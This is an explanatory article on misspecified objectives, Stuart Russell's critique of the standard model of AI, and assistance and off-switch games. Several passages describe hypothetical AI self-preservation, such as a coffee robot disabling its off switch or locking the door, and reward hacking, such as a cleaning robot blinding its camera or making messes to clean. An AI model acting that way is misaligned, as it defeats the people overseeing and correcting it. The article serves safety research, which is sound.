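# Misspecified objectives and the standard model of AI

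## What the standard model of AI is, and how an objective can be wrong

The standard model of artificial intelligence is Stuart Russell's name for the usual way of building intelligent machines, in which people state a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that almost all current AI systems fit this model. An objective is misspecified when it differs from what people want in a way that changes which behavior scores best. A machine with a misspecified objective can work exactly as designed and still do harm. Researchers disagree about why this happens and what to do about it.

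The idea behind the model is older than computers. In Russell's history, Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and take the ends for granted. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added probabilities, arguing that a person should weigh each possible outcome by how likely it is. Daniel Bernoulli then replaced money with utility, an inner quantity. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One such condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The founders of AI needed a working notion of intelligence in the 1940s and 1950s, and this one prevailed. On this view, the better a machine is at choosing actions likely to bring about its objectives, the more intelligent it is. Unlike a person,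 a machine has no objectives of its own, so in the standard model people supply them.

### One pattern, several fields

An *agent* is anything that perceives and acts, including people, robots, companies and thermostats. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. An *objective function* assigns a number to the results of behavior, and *optimization* is the search for the behavior with the best number. Some fields maximize this number and call it reward or utility, while others minimize it and call it cost or loss, but changing the sign converts one into the other.

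Route search is the simplest case. A navigation program has a map that assigns a number to each stretch of road, such as its driving time in minutes, and a test for whether it has reached the destination. It compares sequences of turns and returns the one with the lowest total. If driving past a school at closing time saves twenty seconds, the program returns that route, because its objective includes only driving time.

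Reinforcement learning handles cases where the agent has to find out by trial what its actions lead to. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook of the field, set out the formalism in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step $t$ the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and one step later it receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$. The *reward function* is the rule that produces these numbers. The agent adjusts its policy so as to raise the expected value of

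$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 39 percent of what it would count for on the next step.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its learning component detects only whether the battery is high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns +1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward is −3. Nothing else in the objective represents the rescuer. If the −3 were replaced with 0, the best policy would never go home to recharge, because searching on a low battery would either bring in cans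 or end in a rescue that recharged the battery without penalty. The error would be in the reward someone specified, not in the learning algorithm.

Control engineers, who call the agent a controller, do much the same thing with a cost. To hold a room at a target temperature $x^*$, an engineer might choose to minimize

$$J = \sum_t \left[ q\,(x_t - x^*)^2 + r\,u_t^2 \right]$$

where $x_t$ is the temperature at time $t$, $u_t$ is how hard the heating or cooling runs, and $q$ and $r$ are weights. For a large class of systems a standard calculation then yields the best possible controller for that cost. It does not yield $q$ and $r$. Engineers commonly guess the weights, watch the resulting "optimal" controller in simulation, dislike something about it, and change the weights. So the thing they are really after sits in their own judgment, and the formula is a series of attempts to catch it.

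In supervised learning the machine receives examples with the right answers attached, such as emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. A *loss function* $L$ measures how bad each wrong answer is, and training looks for the predictor $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

If a spam filter's loss is 1 for every mistake, the formula treats hiding a job offer in the spam folder and letting an advertisement through as equally bad. Hardly anyone would agree, but somebody has to change the formula to weight them differently. Training for large language models starts in the same way, with a loss for failing to predict the next word of a text.

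These fields use very different mathematics, but in all of them people decide what counts as success and the machine works out how to achieve it.

The objective is easy to specify for some tasks. Russell and Norvig, in the fourth edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, observe that chess and shortest-path problems come with an objective built in, but driving doesn't. Reaching the destination safely is not enough of an objective for a self-driving car. Every road carries some risk from other drivers and failing equipment, so a car with a strict goal of safety would stay in the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk a faster trip is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for the passenger's sake. Russell and Norvig doubt that anyone can easily answer such questions in advance.

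### True objectives and proxies

The *true objective* is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy objective* is the measure that the machine optimizes instead. Designers often use a proxy knowingly, because the true objective takes too long to evaluate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Its designers might care about how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend a few hours on each of thousands of training runs, so the designers use a measure that is quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

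A proxy that differs from the true objective is misspecified only if the difference changes which behavior is best. For example, adding the same constant $c$ to every reward in a task that never ends raises every policy's score by $c/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The ranking of policies stays the same, so the agent has no reason to behave differently.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in a maze. Designers often give a robot a reward of −1 for each step until it gets out, so that faster escapes score higher. If they add 2 to every reward, each step inside the maze earns +1, and the best policy is to stay there.

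Sutton and Barto give a less dramatic example in an exercise. A designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and after much training the robot has not improved. The designer wanted it to escape quickly but left speed out of the objective. An escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand both score 1, so every policy that eventually gets out is optimal.

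A proxy can also look fine until someone optimizes it. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed this about monetary policy in 1975, and the usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on university audits, *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Amodei and colleagues apply the law to the cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions, the amount of bleach the robot uses may closely track how much cleaning it does. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

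### Three faults in a cleaning robot

The same imaginary robot helps distinguish three things that can go wrong, each of which needs a different fix.

The objective may leave something out. Suppose that the robot earns one point for each mess it removes and loses a hundredth of a point for each second it takes. A vase stands in its path, and going around would take three seconds. The detour would lose 0.03 points and breaking the vase would lose none, so the best policy breaks the vase. The objective gives vases zero weight, and an agent that optimizes hard will give up any amount of something with zero weight for a tiny gain in something that counts. Harm to something the objective leaves out is called a *side effect*. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the objective would still leave out electrical sockets, walls, and anything else nobody thought to list.

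The robot may also be able to game its objective. If the designers reward it for seeing no messes, it can disable its own vision or cover the messes with something its camera cannot see through. Rewarding it for each mess it cleans up prevents this, but the robot can then make messes in order to clean them. In the vase example, it would even gain a point for sweeping up the broken pottery if that counts as a mess. Scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose is called *reward hacking*. An observer can usually tell it from a side effect by looking at the office afterwards, since a side effect leaves a clean floor and a broken vase, while a robot that has blinded itself leaves the floor dirty despite its perfect score.

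Finally, the objective may be right but the robot may learn it badly. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet, and another whose methods are safe in an office but dangerous on a factory floor. On their account, these problems would disappear with unlimited data and perfect learning, while those of the vase and the camera would remain. Better learning might well make those two worse, because a more capable robot is better at finding the trick with the camera.

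A system that has learned the wrong goal can look like one that was given a bad objective. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this goal misgeneralisation, where a system follows an objective correctly in training but applies it in unintended ways elsewhere. Suppose a robot trains in offices where rubbish is the only thing ever on the floor. "Remove the rubbish" and "clear the floor" earn identical scores there, so the robot could learn either, and the difference shows only when somebody puts a laptop bag on the floor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats this as a danger even with a perfect specification, since the system behaves as intended throughout training and safety testing and diverges only in use. In principle, designers can tell the two problems apart simply by scoring the harmful behavior with the objective as written. If throwing out the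 bag scores well, the objective was wrong, and if it scores badly, the robot learned something other than what the designers wrote.

Safety engineers have their own terms for this division. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities in AI safety, separates *specification*, which defines how a system should behave, from *validation*, which checks that the specification serves the people it is meant for, and *verification*, which checks that the finished system meets the specification. Validation should catch the vase and camera failures. A robot that throws out laptop bags against its written objective is a matter for verification, and that objective could pass every validation check.

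Researchers disagree about what a wrong objective is a sign of. It may simply be a mistake in one design, where whoever wrote the reward forgot the vase and should write a better one. Amodei and colleagues class such cases as accidents of a kind that almost every engineering discipline has to deal with, although they suspect that a few general causes lie behind many of them. Russell blames the practice of giving machines fixed objectives at all, and calls the standard model itself "a mistake". Others look at the organizations that build and release the systems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute judges that established methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and it wants research into the internal processes that leave safeguards out. A person could hold all of these views, but they call for different work. If the problem is one reward function, its designer can rewrite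 it. If the problem is fixed objectives as such, the next reward function will also be flawed. If the problem is how a company decides what to check before release, a better theory of objectives may never reach the product.

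## The view that fixed objectives are a design flaw

Russell's argument against the standard model runs roughly as follows:

1. Outside games and laboratories, people can seldom state an objective completely and correctly.
2. A machine that optimizes hard will often sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out.
3. A capable machine will act to prevent interference, because it will score badly if someone switches it off or changes its objective.
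4. So the more capable the machine, the more harm a wrong objective does.

Russell calls the difficulty of stating objectives the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and everything did, including his food, drink and family. His wish was clear, but it left out the things he didn't want turned to gold. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026) uses the name for a poorly thought-out prompt to an advanced AI, where the objective is a sentence that any user can type.

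Russell also often uses the example of fetching coffee. When one person asks another to fetch some, both know that the coffee doesn't matter more than everything else. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell listed some of the unspoken conditions, such as not killing anyone to get the coffee, not emptying his bank account, and not trudging 300 miles across the desert. A machine built on the standard model observes none of these conditions unless someone writes them into its objective.

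The coffee robot also illustrates the claim about interference, which Russell sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 2 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch first takes time, which lowers the score by 0.01. The robot's expected score is 0.98 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables it. The robot therefore does best by disabling the switch, although nobody gave it a drive to survive.

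Russell grants that people can get away with giving weak machines the wrong objective, because they can reset the machine, fix the objective and try again. Giving the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than people, he argues, is like setting up a chess match against it, which people would lose.

### A definition made for people

Russell traces the problem to the field's definition of intelligence as success in achieving one's objectives. That definition is reasonable for people, who may pursue their own ends, but Russell thinks the founders of AI were wrong to apply it to machines. He would instead judge machines by whether their actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. Those objectives are in people's heads, so a machine can only have evidence about them.

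Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to go to the airport, and on the way a hospital calls to say that the passenger's child is in the emergency room. If reaching the airport is the car's whole objective, the call gives it no reason to change course. But if the instruction was only evidence of what the passenger wanted, the call is newer and better evidence, and the car should at least ask whether to go to the hospital instead.

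Russell finds the same "bug" in economics, statistics, control theory and operations research. Economics comes closest to an exception in its work on principals and agents, where economists study how an employer can get useful work out of an employee who would rather be doing something else.

Russell still accepts the standard model as a special case, suitable wherever people can completely specify the objectives that matter within the machine's scope of action. The old definition is therefore coherent, but using it means assuming that the objective is complete. Russell argues that people are irrational to deploy a machine on that assumption when there is a significant chance that it is false. The strength of this argument depends on how often objectives turn out to be incomplete.

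### From a bottle factory to a textbook

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagines a bottle factory whose program maximizes productivity. The owner goes bankrupt under a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagines a machine that learns when to push the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

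Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." His warning concerns machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for people to interfere effectively once they have started them. Checkers programs of the time could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of training, and Wiener thought that people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it mattered. The owner of the bottle factory meets no resistance but finds out too late. Russell goes further. He doubts that people can ever be "quite sure" of the purpose, and he expects a capable machine to obstruct them when they try to correct it.

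Russell came to this view gradually. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, in the mid-1990s, had a section, which he now calls equivocal, on what would happen if AI succeeded. The third edition, in 2010, covered the idea of losing control at greater length, and by then that idea was fairly widespread outside the field. Around 2013 he decided that the field had been thinking about AI the wrong way altogether.

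"Of Myths and Moonshine", a 2014 comment on the website Edge, made this argument and stated the problem of omissions mathematically. If a system optimizes a function of $n$ variables, but the objective depends on only $k < n$ of them, it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017) reprints the passage.

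For example, suppose a factory can draw on 100 units of river water, using $x$ and leaving $100 - x$ in the river. If output rises with $x$ and the objective counts only output, the best plan is $x = 100$ and the river runs dry. If production used no water, the same objective would give the factory no reason to take water from the river, which is why Russell wrote "often" and not "always". Researchers have since proved theorems about when leaving a variable out of the objective does harm.

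In the comment, Russell also proposed that researchers stop pursuing pure intelligence and instead build intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, according to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) from CSER, a Cambridge research center that studies existential risk. Fusion researchers similarly treat containment as part of their work.

*Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book, named the standard model, answered many skeptics, and proposed a replacement in which the machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behavior. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* had taught students the standard model for about a quarter of a century, defining the goal of AI as creating systems that try to maximize expected utility, with the objective supplied by their designers. The fourth edition, published in 2020, no longer assumes that the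 objective is fixed or that the system knows it.

Russell's 2022 essay in *Daedalus* simplifies the argument. He holds that a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who are imperfect at specifying what they want, and that the machine doesn't have to become conscious or invent its own goals. The essay is also more pessimistic about enforcement. Russell thinks that economic incentives would favor rigorous safety standards, since one company's failure would damage the whole industry, but that somebody could still remove the safeguards on purpose. Given the world's record with malware, he has little hope of preventing that.

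### Russell's position in October 2026

In an October 2026 interview with the technology news site The Information, titled "Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible", Russell said he was not surprised by OpenAI's recent decision not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of alignment concerns. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, reports that Russell first used the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014 and now regrets it. People have taken it to mean that the only solution is a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want, which Russell considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that people can align a machine once and then leave it to run by itself.

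This is less of a reversal than it sounds. "Aligned" could always describe either a machine given the right objective or one that keeps learning what people want, and Russell has argued for the second since at least 2019. The word was already causing confusion in 2017, when Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, complained that AI researchers tended to explain "value-aligned" as matching the user's values, while Russell had written about the values of the human race. An assistant that served only its user might collect a prescription by jumping the queue or stealing it. Russell also doesn't want to install a single moral code. When an essay in the magazine *Noema* insisted that alignment must respect plural belief systems and worldviews, he replied in the magazine's *Human-Compatible AI* that he didn't disagree and that machines could handle such differences.

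In the same interview Russell criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. He wants governments to certify models before companies can sell them, as they do with passenger aircraft. Certification could stop a company from selling a badly designed system, but it would do much less to stop someone from deliberately removing the safeguards, which Russell worried about in 2022.

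### Which premises carry the conclusion

A machine that defended a complete and correct objective would be doing what people wanted, so the argument depends on the claim that people can't write complete objectives. Russell has made that claim in stronger and weaker forms. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports a strong version, in which nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat. That is probably true, but it isn't enough to support the argument, because most omissions don't matter much. The *Noema* exchange includes the remark that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe.

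The argument needs a narrower claim, that objectives for machines with wide powers will often contain a serious error that nobody notices in time. How plausible this is depends on what the machine can do. In the October interview, Russell described a robot that can only move around a laboratory. People can safely tell it to go to the elevator or fetch a visitor because they can foresee most of the consequences. They can't foresee most of the consequences of instructing a machine with many more options.

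Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist whose talk Russell answered in his 2014 comment, also thought reach was important but drew a different lesson from it. He argues in Edge's *The Myth Of AI* that a swarm of small killer drones is equally dangerous whether teenagers or an algorithm direct it, so society should worry about the drones. Russell points out in his comment that a machine on the internet already has access to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. Restricting dangerous equipment would help against both teenagers and algorithms, but screens and infrastructure are hard to restrict because everyone uses them all day.

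The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputes the claim about sacrifice. He argued that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of human goals would understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that the program might understand this and still give the problems no weight, because its objective leaves them out. Greater skill doesn't change a program's objective, just as making a self-driving car a better driver doesn't cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

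That seems right about machines that optimize a fixed objective, because knowing what people care about doesn't change which plan scores best. But the argument doesn't settle whether the machines people build will work this way. If the training that makes a system capable also makes its behavior depend on something like common sense, Brooks could be wrong about what is possible and still right about most real systems.

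The argument that a misspecified objective could be catastrophic depends most on the claim that the machine will interfere with attempts to correct it. Without interference, someone would notice the error, stop the machine and correct the objective, so the damage would be limited to what happened in the meantime, as in Wiener's factory. That damage can be serious, but engineers have plenty of experience with such failures. If the machine prevents the correction, people may not get another chance to fix the objective.

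Most of the usual dismissals target this part of the argument. Many AI researchers say that people can always just switch the machine off. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of that, and that we can no more "just" switch it off than we can beat the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, have argued that machines won't try to survive or dominate unless people build such drives into them. Russell answers that these drives arise anyway, as subgoals of whatever objective people do build in. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the same argument in September 2026. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

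These replies work only for a machine that can represent its off switch and act on it. A chess program has a fixed objective but never tries to prevent shutdown, because it represents only the board. Designers could also penalize disabling the switch. In the coffee example, a penalty of 0.05 lowers that plan's score to 0.94, so the robot leaves the switch alone. But it might then lock the door to keep people from reaching the switch, and the designers would need to penalize that too. The interference claim therefore depends on the incompleteness claim, because people can't simply forbid interference unless they can list all its forms.

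Another proposal is to build only narrow tools. Russell replies that LeCun developed convolutional neural networks, which became one of the foundations of modern AI, while working on a check-reading system. This is good evidence that narrow projects can produce general techniques, though it doesn't show that the check reader was dangerous. Russell's stronger point is that many useful tools, such as a household robot that looks after the dog, have to perceive the world and act in it.

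Some critics object to the whole subject. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told the French newspaper *Libération* in October 2026 that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that its dominance of public debate is very harmful (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). This objection bears on the most extreme version of Russell's argument, in which the machine can outplan everyone, but it has less force against the rest. A bottle factory can bankrupt its owner with almost no intelligence, and a machine needs only modest planning ability to work out that being switched off could stop it from delivering coffee.

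It is less clear whether all present systems have a fixed objective. A route planner has one because somebody wrote it. When CNN (2023) asked about large language models, Russell said that we don't know whether they have learned internal goals of their own, or what those goals might be. Such goals would not be reassuring, but nobody would have stated them, so the problem would only partly fit the diagnosis that people state objectives badly.

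Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that fixed objectives are dangerous in capable machines. Calling this a design flaw would be odd if every possible design had the same danger. Russell's case for abandoning the standard model therefore also depends on whether machines that remain uncertain about what people want would do better.

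## The proposed remedy: machines uncertain about what people want

Russell's replacement for the standard model has three principles, which he set out in *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine doesn't know what those preferences are.
3. Whatever the machine learns about them comes ultimately from human behavior.

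*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still uses these three principles to state the alignment problem formally.

Preferences here cover how a person would rank entire futures, including risky ones. Russell counts choices, inaction, commands, permissions, artifacts and social structures as behavior. A vase that has survived for years in a busy office is evidence of people's preferences, because they have evidently been walking around it. The machine still has to interpret such evidence sensibly. If it watched someone lose at chess and assumed that people never make mistakes, it would conclude that the player wanted to lose.

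The first principle still gives the machine a fixed objective, but the machine doesn't know what that objective amounts to. Instead of writing down what people want, designers have to write down what people *might* want and how people's behavior counts as evidence of what they do want.

### The assistance game

Three years before the book, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Russell was one of the authors. They defined a game between a human $H$ and a robot $R$, now usually known as an assistance game, with these parts:

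- a set $\mathcal{S}$ of states of the world
- a set of actions for each player, $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$
- a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ for how likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions
- a set $\Theta$ of possible values for a parameter $\theta$, which represents what the human wants
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players share
- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, which gives the probability of each starting state and each $\theta$ before play begins
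- a discount rate $\gamma$

At the start, chance draws a state and a value of $\theta$ from the prior. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and earn the same reward. The robot sees what the human did but not how much reward it brought, since that would give $\theta$ away. It then updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

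Here $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that a human who wants $\theta$ takes action $a^H$ in state $s$. If people who want tea hardly ever reach for the coffee tin, reaching for it is strong evidence that someone doesn't want tea.

The best pair of policies for the human and the robot is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The robot needs no separate reward for learning, nor the human for teaching, because both activities raise the total they share. Unlike the employee in economists' models, who is also reluctant to do the work, the robot lacks only information about what the human wants.

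Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play its part in a best pair of policies by tracking only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. That makes the pair far easier to compute than in most games where players hold private information. But the pair is the best the two could do if they agreed on their policies in advance, and a person can't be programmed to follow the human's policy. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis. He did not think that simply building current systems to solve such games would meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction.

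The basic game also assumes that the human knows what she wants and never changes her mind. Later versions relax these assumptions. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the human has to try things to find out what she likes, and a robot that ignores this can do worse than no robot at all. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets her preferences change from round to round. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits earlier work by Alan Fern and colleagues with introducing assistance games, under the name "hidden-goal MDPs".

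### Why a person would teach the robot

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to develop around 2000, might already seem to solve this problem. It reverses reinforcement learning by inferring from behavior which reward function that behavior optimizes. A robot could therefore learn what people want by watching them, and then pursue it.

One easily fixed flaw in this plan is that the robot would adopt the reward of the person it watched. After observing her morning routine, it would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the reward remains the human's, so the robot makes her coffee while she washes.

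The other flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do their tasks efficiently, as if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who knows the robot is learning might stop to show it where the spare beans are, or explain what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrate this with an example in which a human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Then the robot, acting alone, makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

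Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that she likes staples slightly better. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot expects her to do what is best for her at that moment, so it concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 at first but gains her 4.1 when the robot acts.

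With such a robot, her best choice is to make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only when $\theta$ was exactly 0.5. The theorem behind the example proves only that such games exist, but they seem common. Whenever the robot will later act on a larger scale than the human, a small sacrifice now can lead to a large improvement later.

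The same thing happened in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, where an algorithm played the human. In one example, an "expert" demonstration went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration visited both valuable areas. Teaching demonstrations did better on every measure the researchers used.

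Teaching depends on the robot interpreting the lesson correctly. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a person who encodes her preferences in binary through the left and right turns she takes in a maze. She could convey almost anything this way, but if the robot decodes the turns differently, the result could be arbitrarily bad. A robot that assumes only that people are doing roughly what they want learns less from each turn but is much harder to mislead.

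### When uncertainty makes no difference

It is tempting to think that uncertainty by itself makes a machine cautious. It doesn't.

Suppose the office-cleaning robot finds a stack of papers on the floor. With probability 0.7 they are rubbish, and throwing them out is worth +10. With probability 0.3 someone is still sorting them, and throwing them out is worth −15. Leaving them is worth 0. If nobody is around and the robot will never learn more, throwing them out has an expected value of

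$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-15) = 2.5$$

so out they go. A robot that was *certain* that throwing them out was worth 2.5 would do exactly the same.

This holds for long sequences of actions as well. Let $\bar{R}(s,a)$ be the reward averaged over everything the robot thinks $\theta$ might be. For any policy $\pi$ the robot might follow,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t; \theta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar{R}(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

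The robot can average over $\theta$ first because an average of sums equals the sum of the averages, and because nothing that happens along the way carries information about $\theta$. The right-hand side is a standard-model problem with the fixed reward $\bar{R}$. So a robot that is uncertain about $\theta$ but can't learn about it behaves like a standard-model robot, and it has the same reasons to prevent people from switching it off.

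In the office-supplies game, the robot is in this position after the human's turn. If her action leaves it believing that $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, its best policy is to act as though $\theta$ were exactly 1/6.

The argument fails as soon as evidence can arrive. Suppose the robot will observe some evidence $e$ before it chooses an action. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta) \mid e]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)]$$

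On the left, the robot chooses the best action for each thing it might find out, while on the right it makes one choice based on the average. The left side can't be smaller, because the robot could always ignore the evidence. It is larger whenever some possible evidence would make a different action strictly better.

When a robot can ask people what they want, the average reward is no longer enough to decide what it should do. A robot that is certain that throwing out the papers is worth 2.5 gains nothing from asking about them, but an unsure robot with the same average can gain a great deal. For this reason, Russell sees the flow of information about preferences while the machine is running as the main difference between the old and new models. A designer who wants a deferential machine therefore has to make it uncertain about what people want and give it a way to learn from them.

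### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to shutdown. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can also switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a value of 0.

Suppose the proposed action concerns the papers on the floor, and the human knows whether she needs them and decides rationally. Here, that means she allows the action if it helps her and stops it if it harms her.

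| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (0.7) | Someone needs them (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting beats the next best option by 4.5, which is the loss the human prevents ($0.3 \times 15$). She never makes the robot worse off, because she stops it only when stopping is better by the robot's own objective.

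Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this. Write $U$ for the value of the action to the human, and $\Delta$ for the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options. If the human is rational,

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\} \ge 0$$

The first term is the gain from waiting rather than switching off, and the second is the gain from waiting rather than acting at once. For the papers, these gains are 7 and 4.5. The smaller one counts because a robot that didn't wait would choose the better of the other two options. By the theorem, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

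Asking first can be worthwhile even when a robot is fairly sure what a person wants. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) recounts Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice would approve, but asking is still slightly better, at 40.5 compared with 40. The advantage shrinks to zero as Rob becomes certain, and it can turn negative if Alice makes mistakes.

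The theorem also depends on how the robot thinks about the person at the switch. Suppose the robot with the papers expects a shutdown with probability 0.3 but regards it as a random event, like a lightning strike, that has nothing to do with whether the papers matter. Waiting is then worth only $0.7 \times 2.5 = 1.75$, which is less than the 2.5 from acting at once, so the robot disables the switch. A shutdown is as likely as before, but the robot no longer treats it as evidence about the papers. The coffee robot in Russell's argument against the standard model also treated the person at the switch as a random hazard, with a probability of 2 percent.

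Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a 1967 theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who will use information well can't expect to be worse off for receiving it free of charge, which is the inequality about evidence from the averaging argument. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is positive or negative.

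The result assumes that asking is free. If interrupting the human subtracted 5 points, proposing and waiting would be worth 2, and the robot would throw out the papers without asking. Good's theorem also assumes that learning leaves the options and their values unchanged, but Neth points out that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants.

### Reading a written objective as evidence

A designer can't make a robot safe just by making it as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what people want can't choose an action worth proposing. In simulations of the off-switch game, the robot helped the human most when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

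*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes deriving this uncertainty from the reward function that the designer writes. Designers use reward functions because they convey a lot of information compactly, so the robot shouldn't discard what the designer wrote. But a designer usually has certain situations in mind and adjusts the reward until the robot behaves well in those. The robot should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, and remain uncertain about anything those situations didn't test.

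Let $\tilde{r}$ be the written reward, $r^*$ the true one, and $\tilde{M}$ the environment in which the designer developed the robot. Their model assumes that

$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V^*(\tilde{r}, \tilde{M})\big)$$

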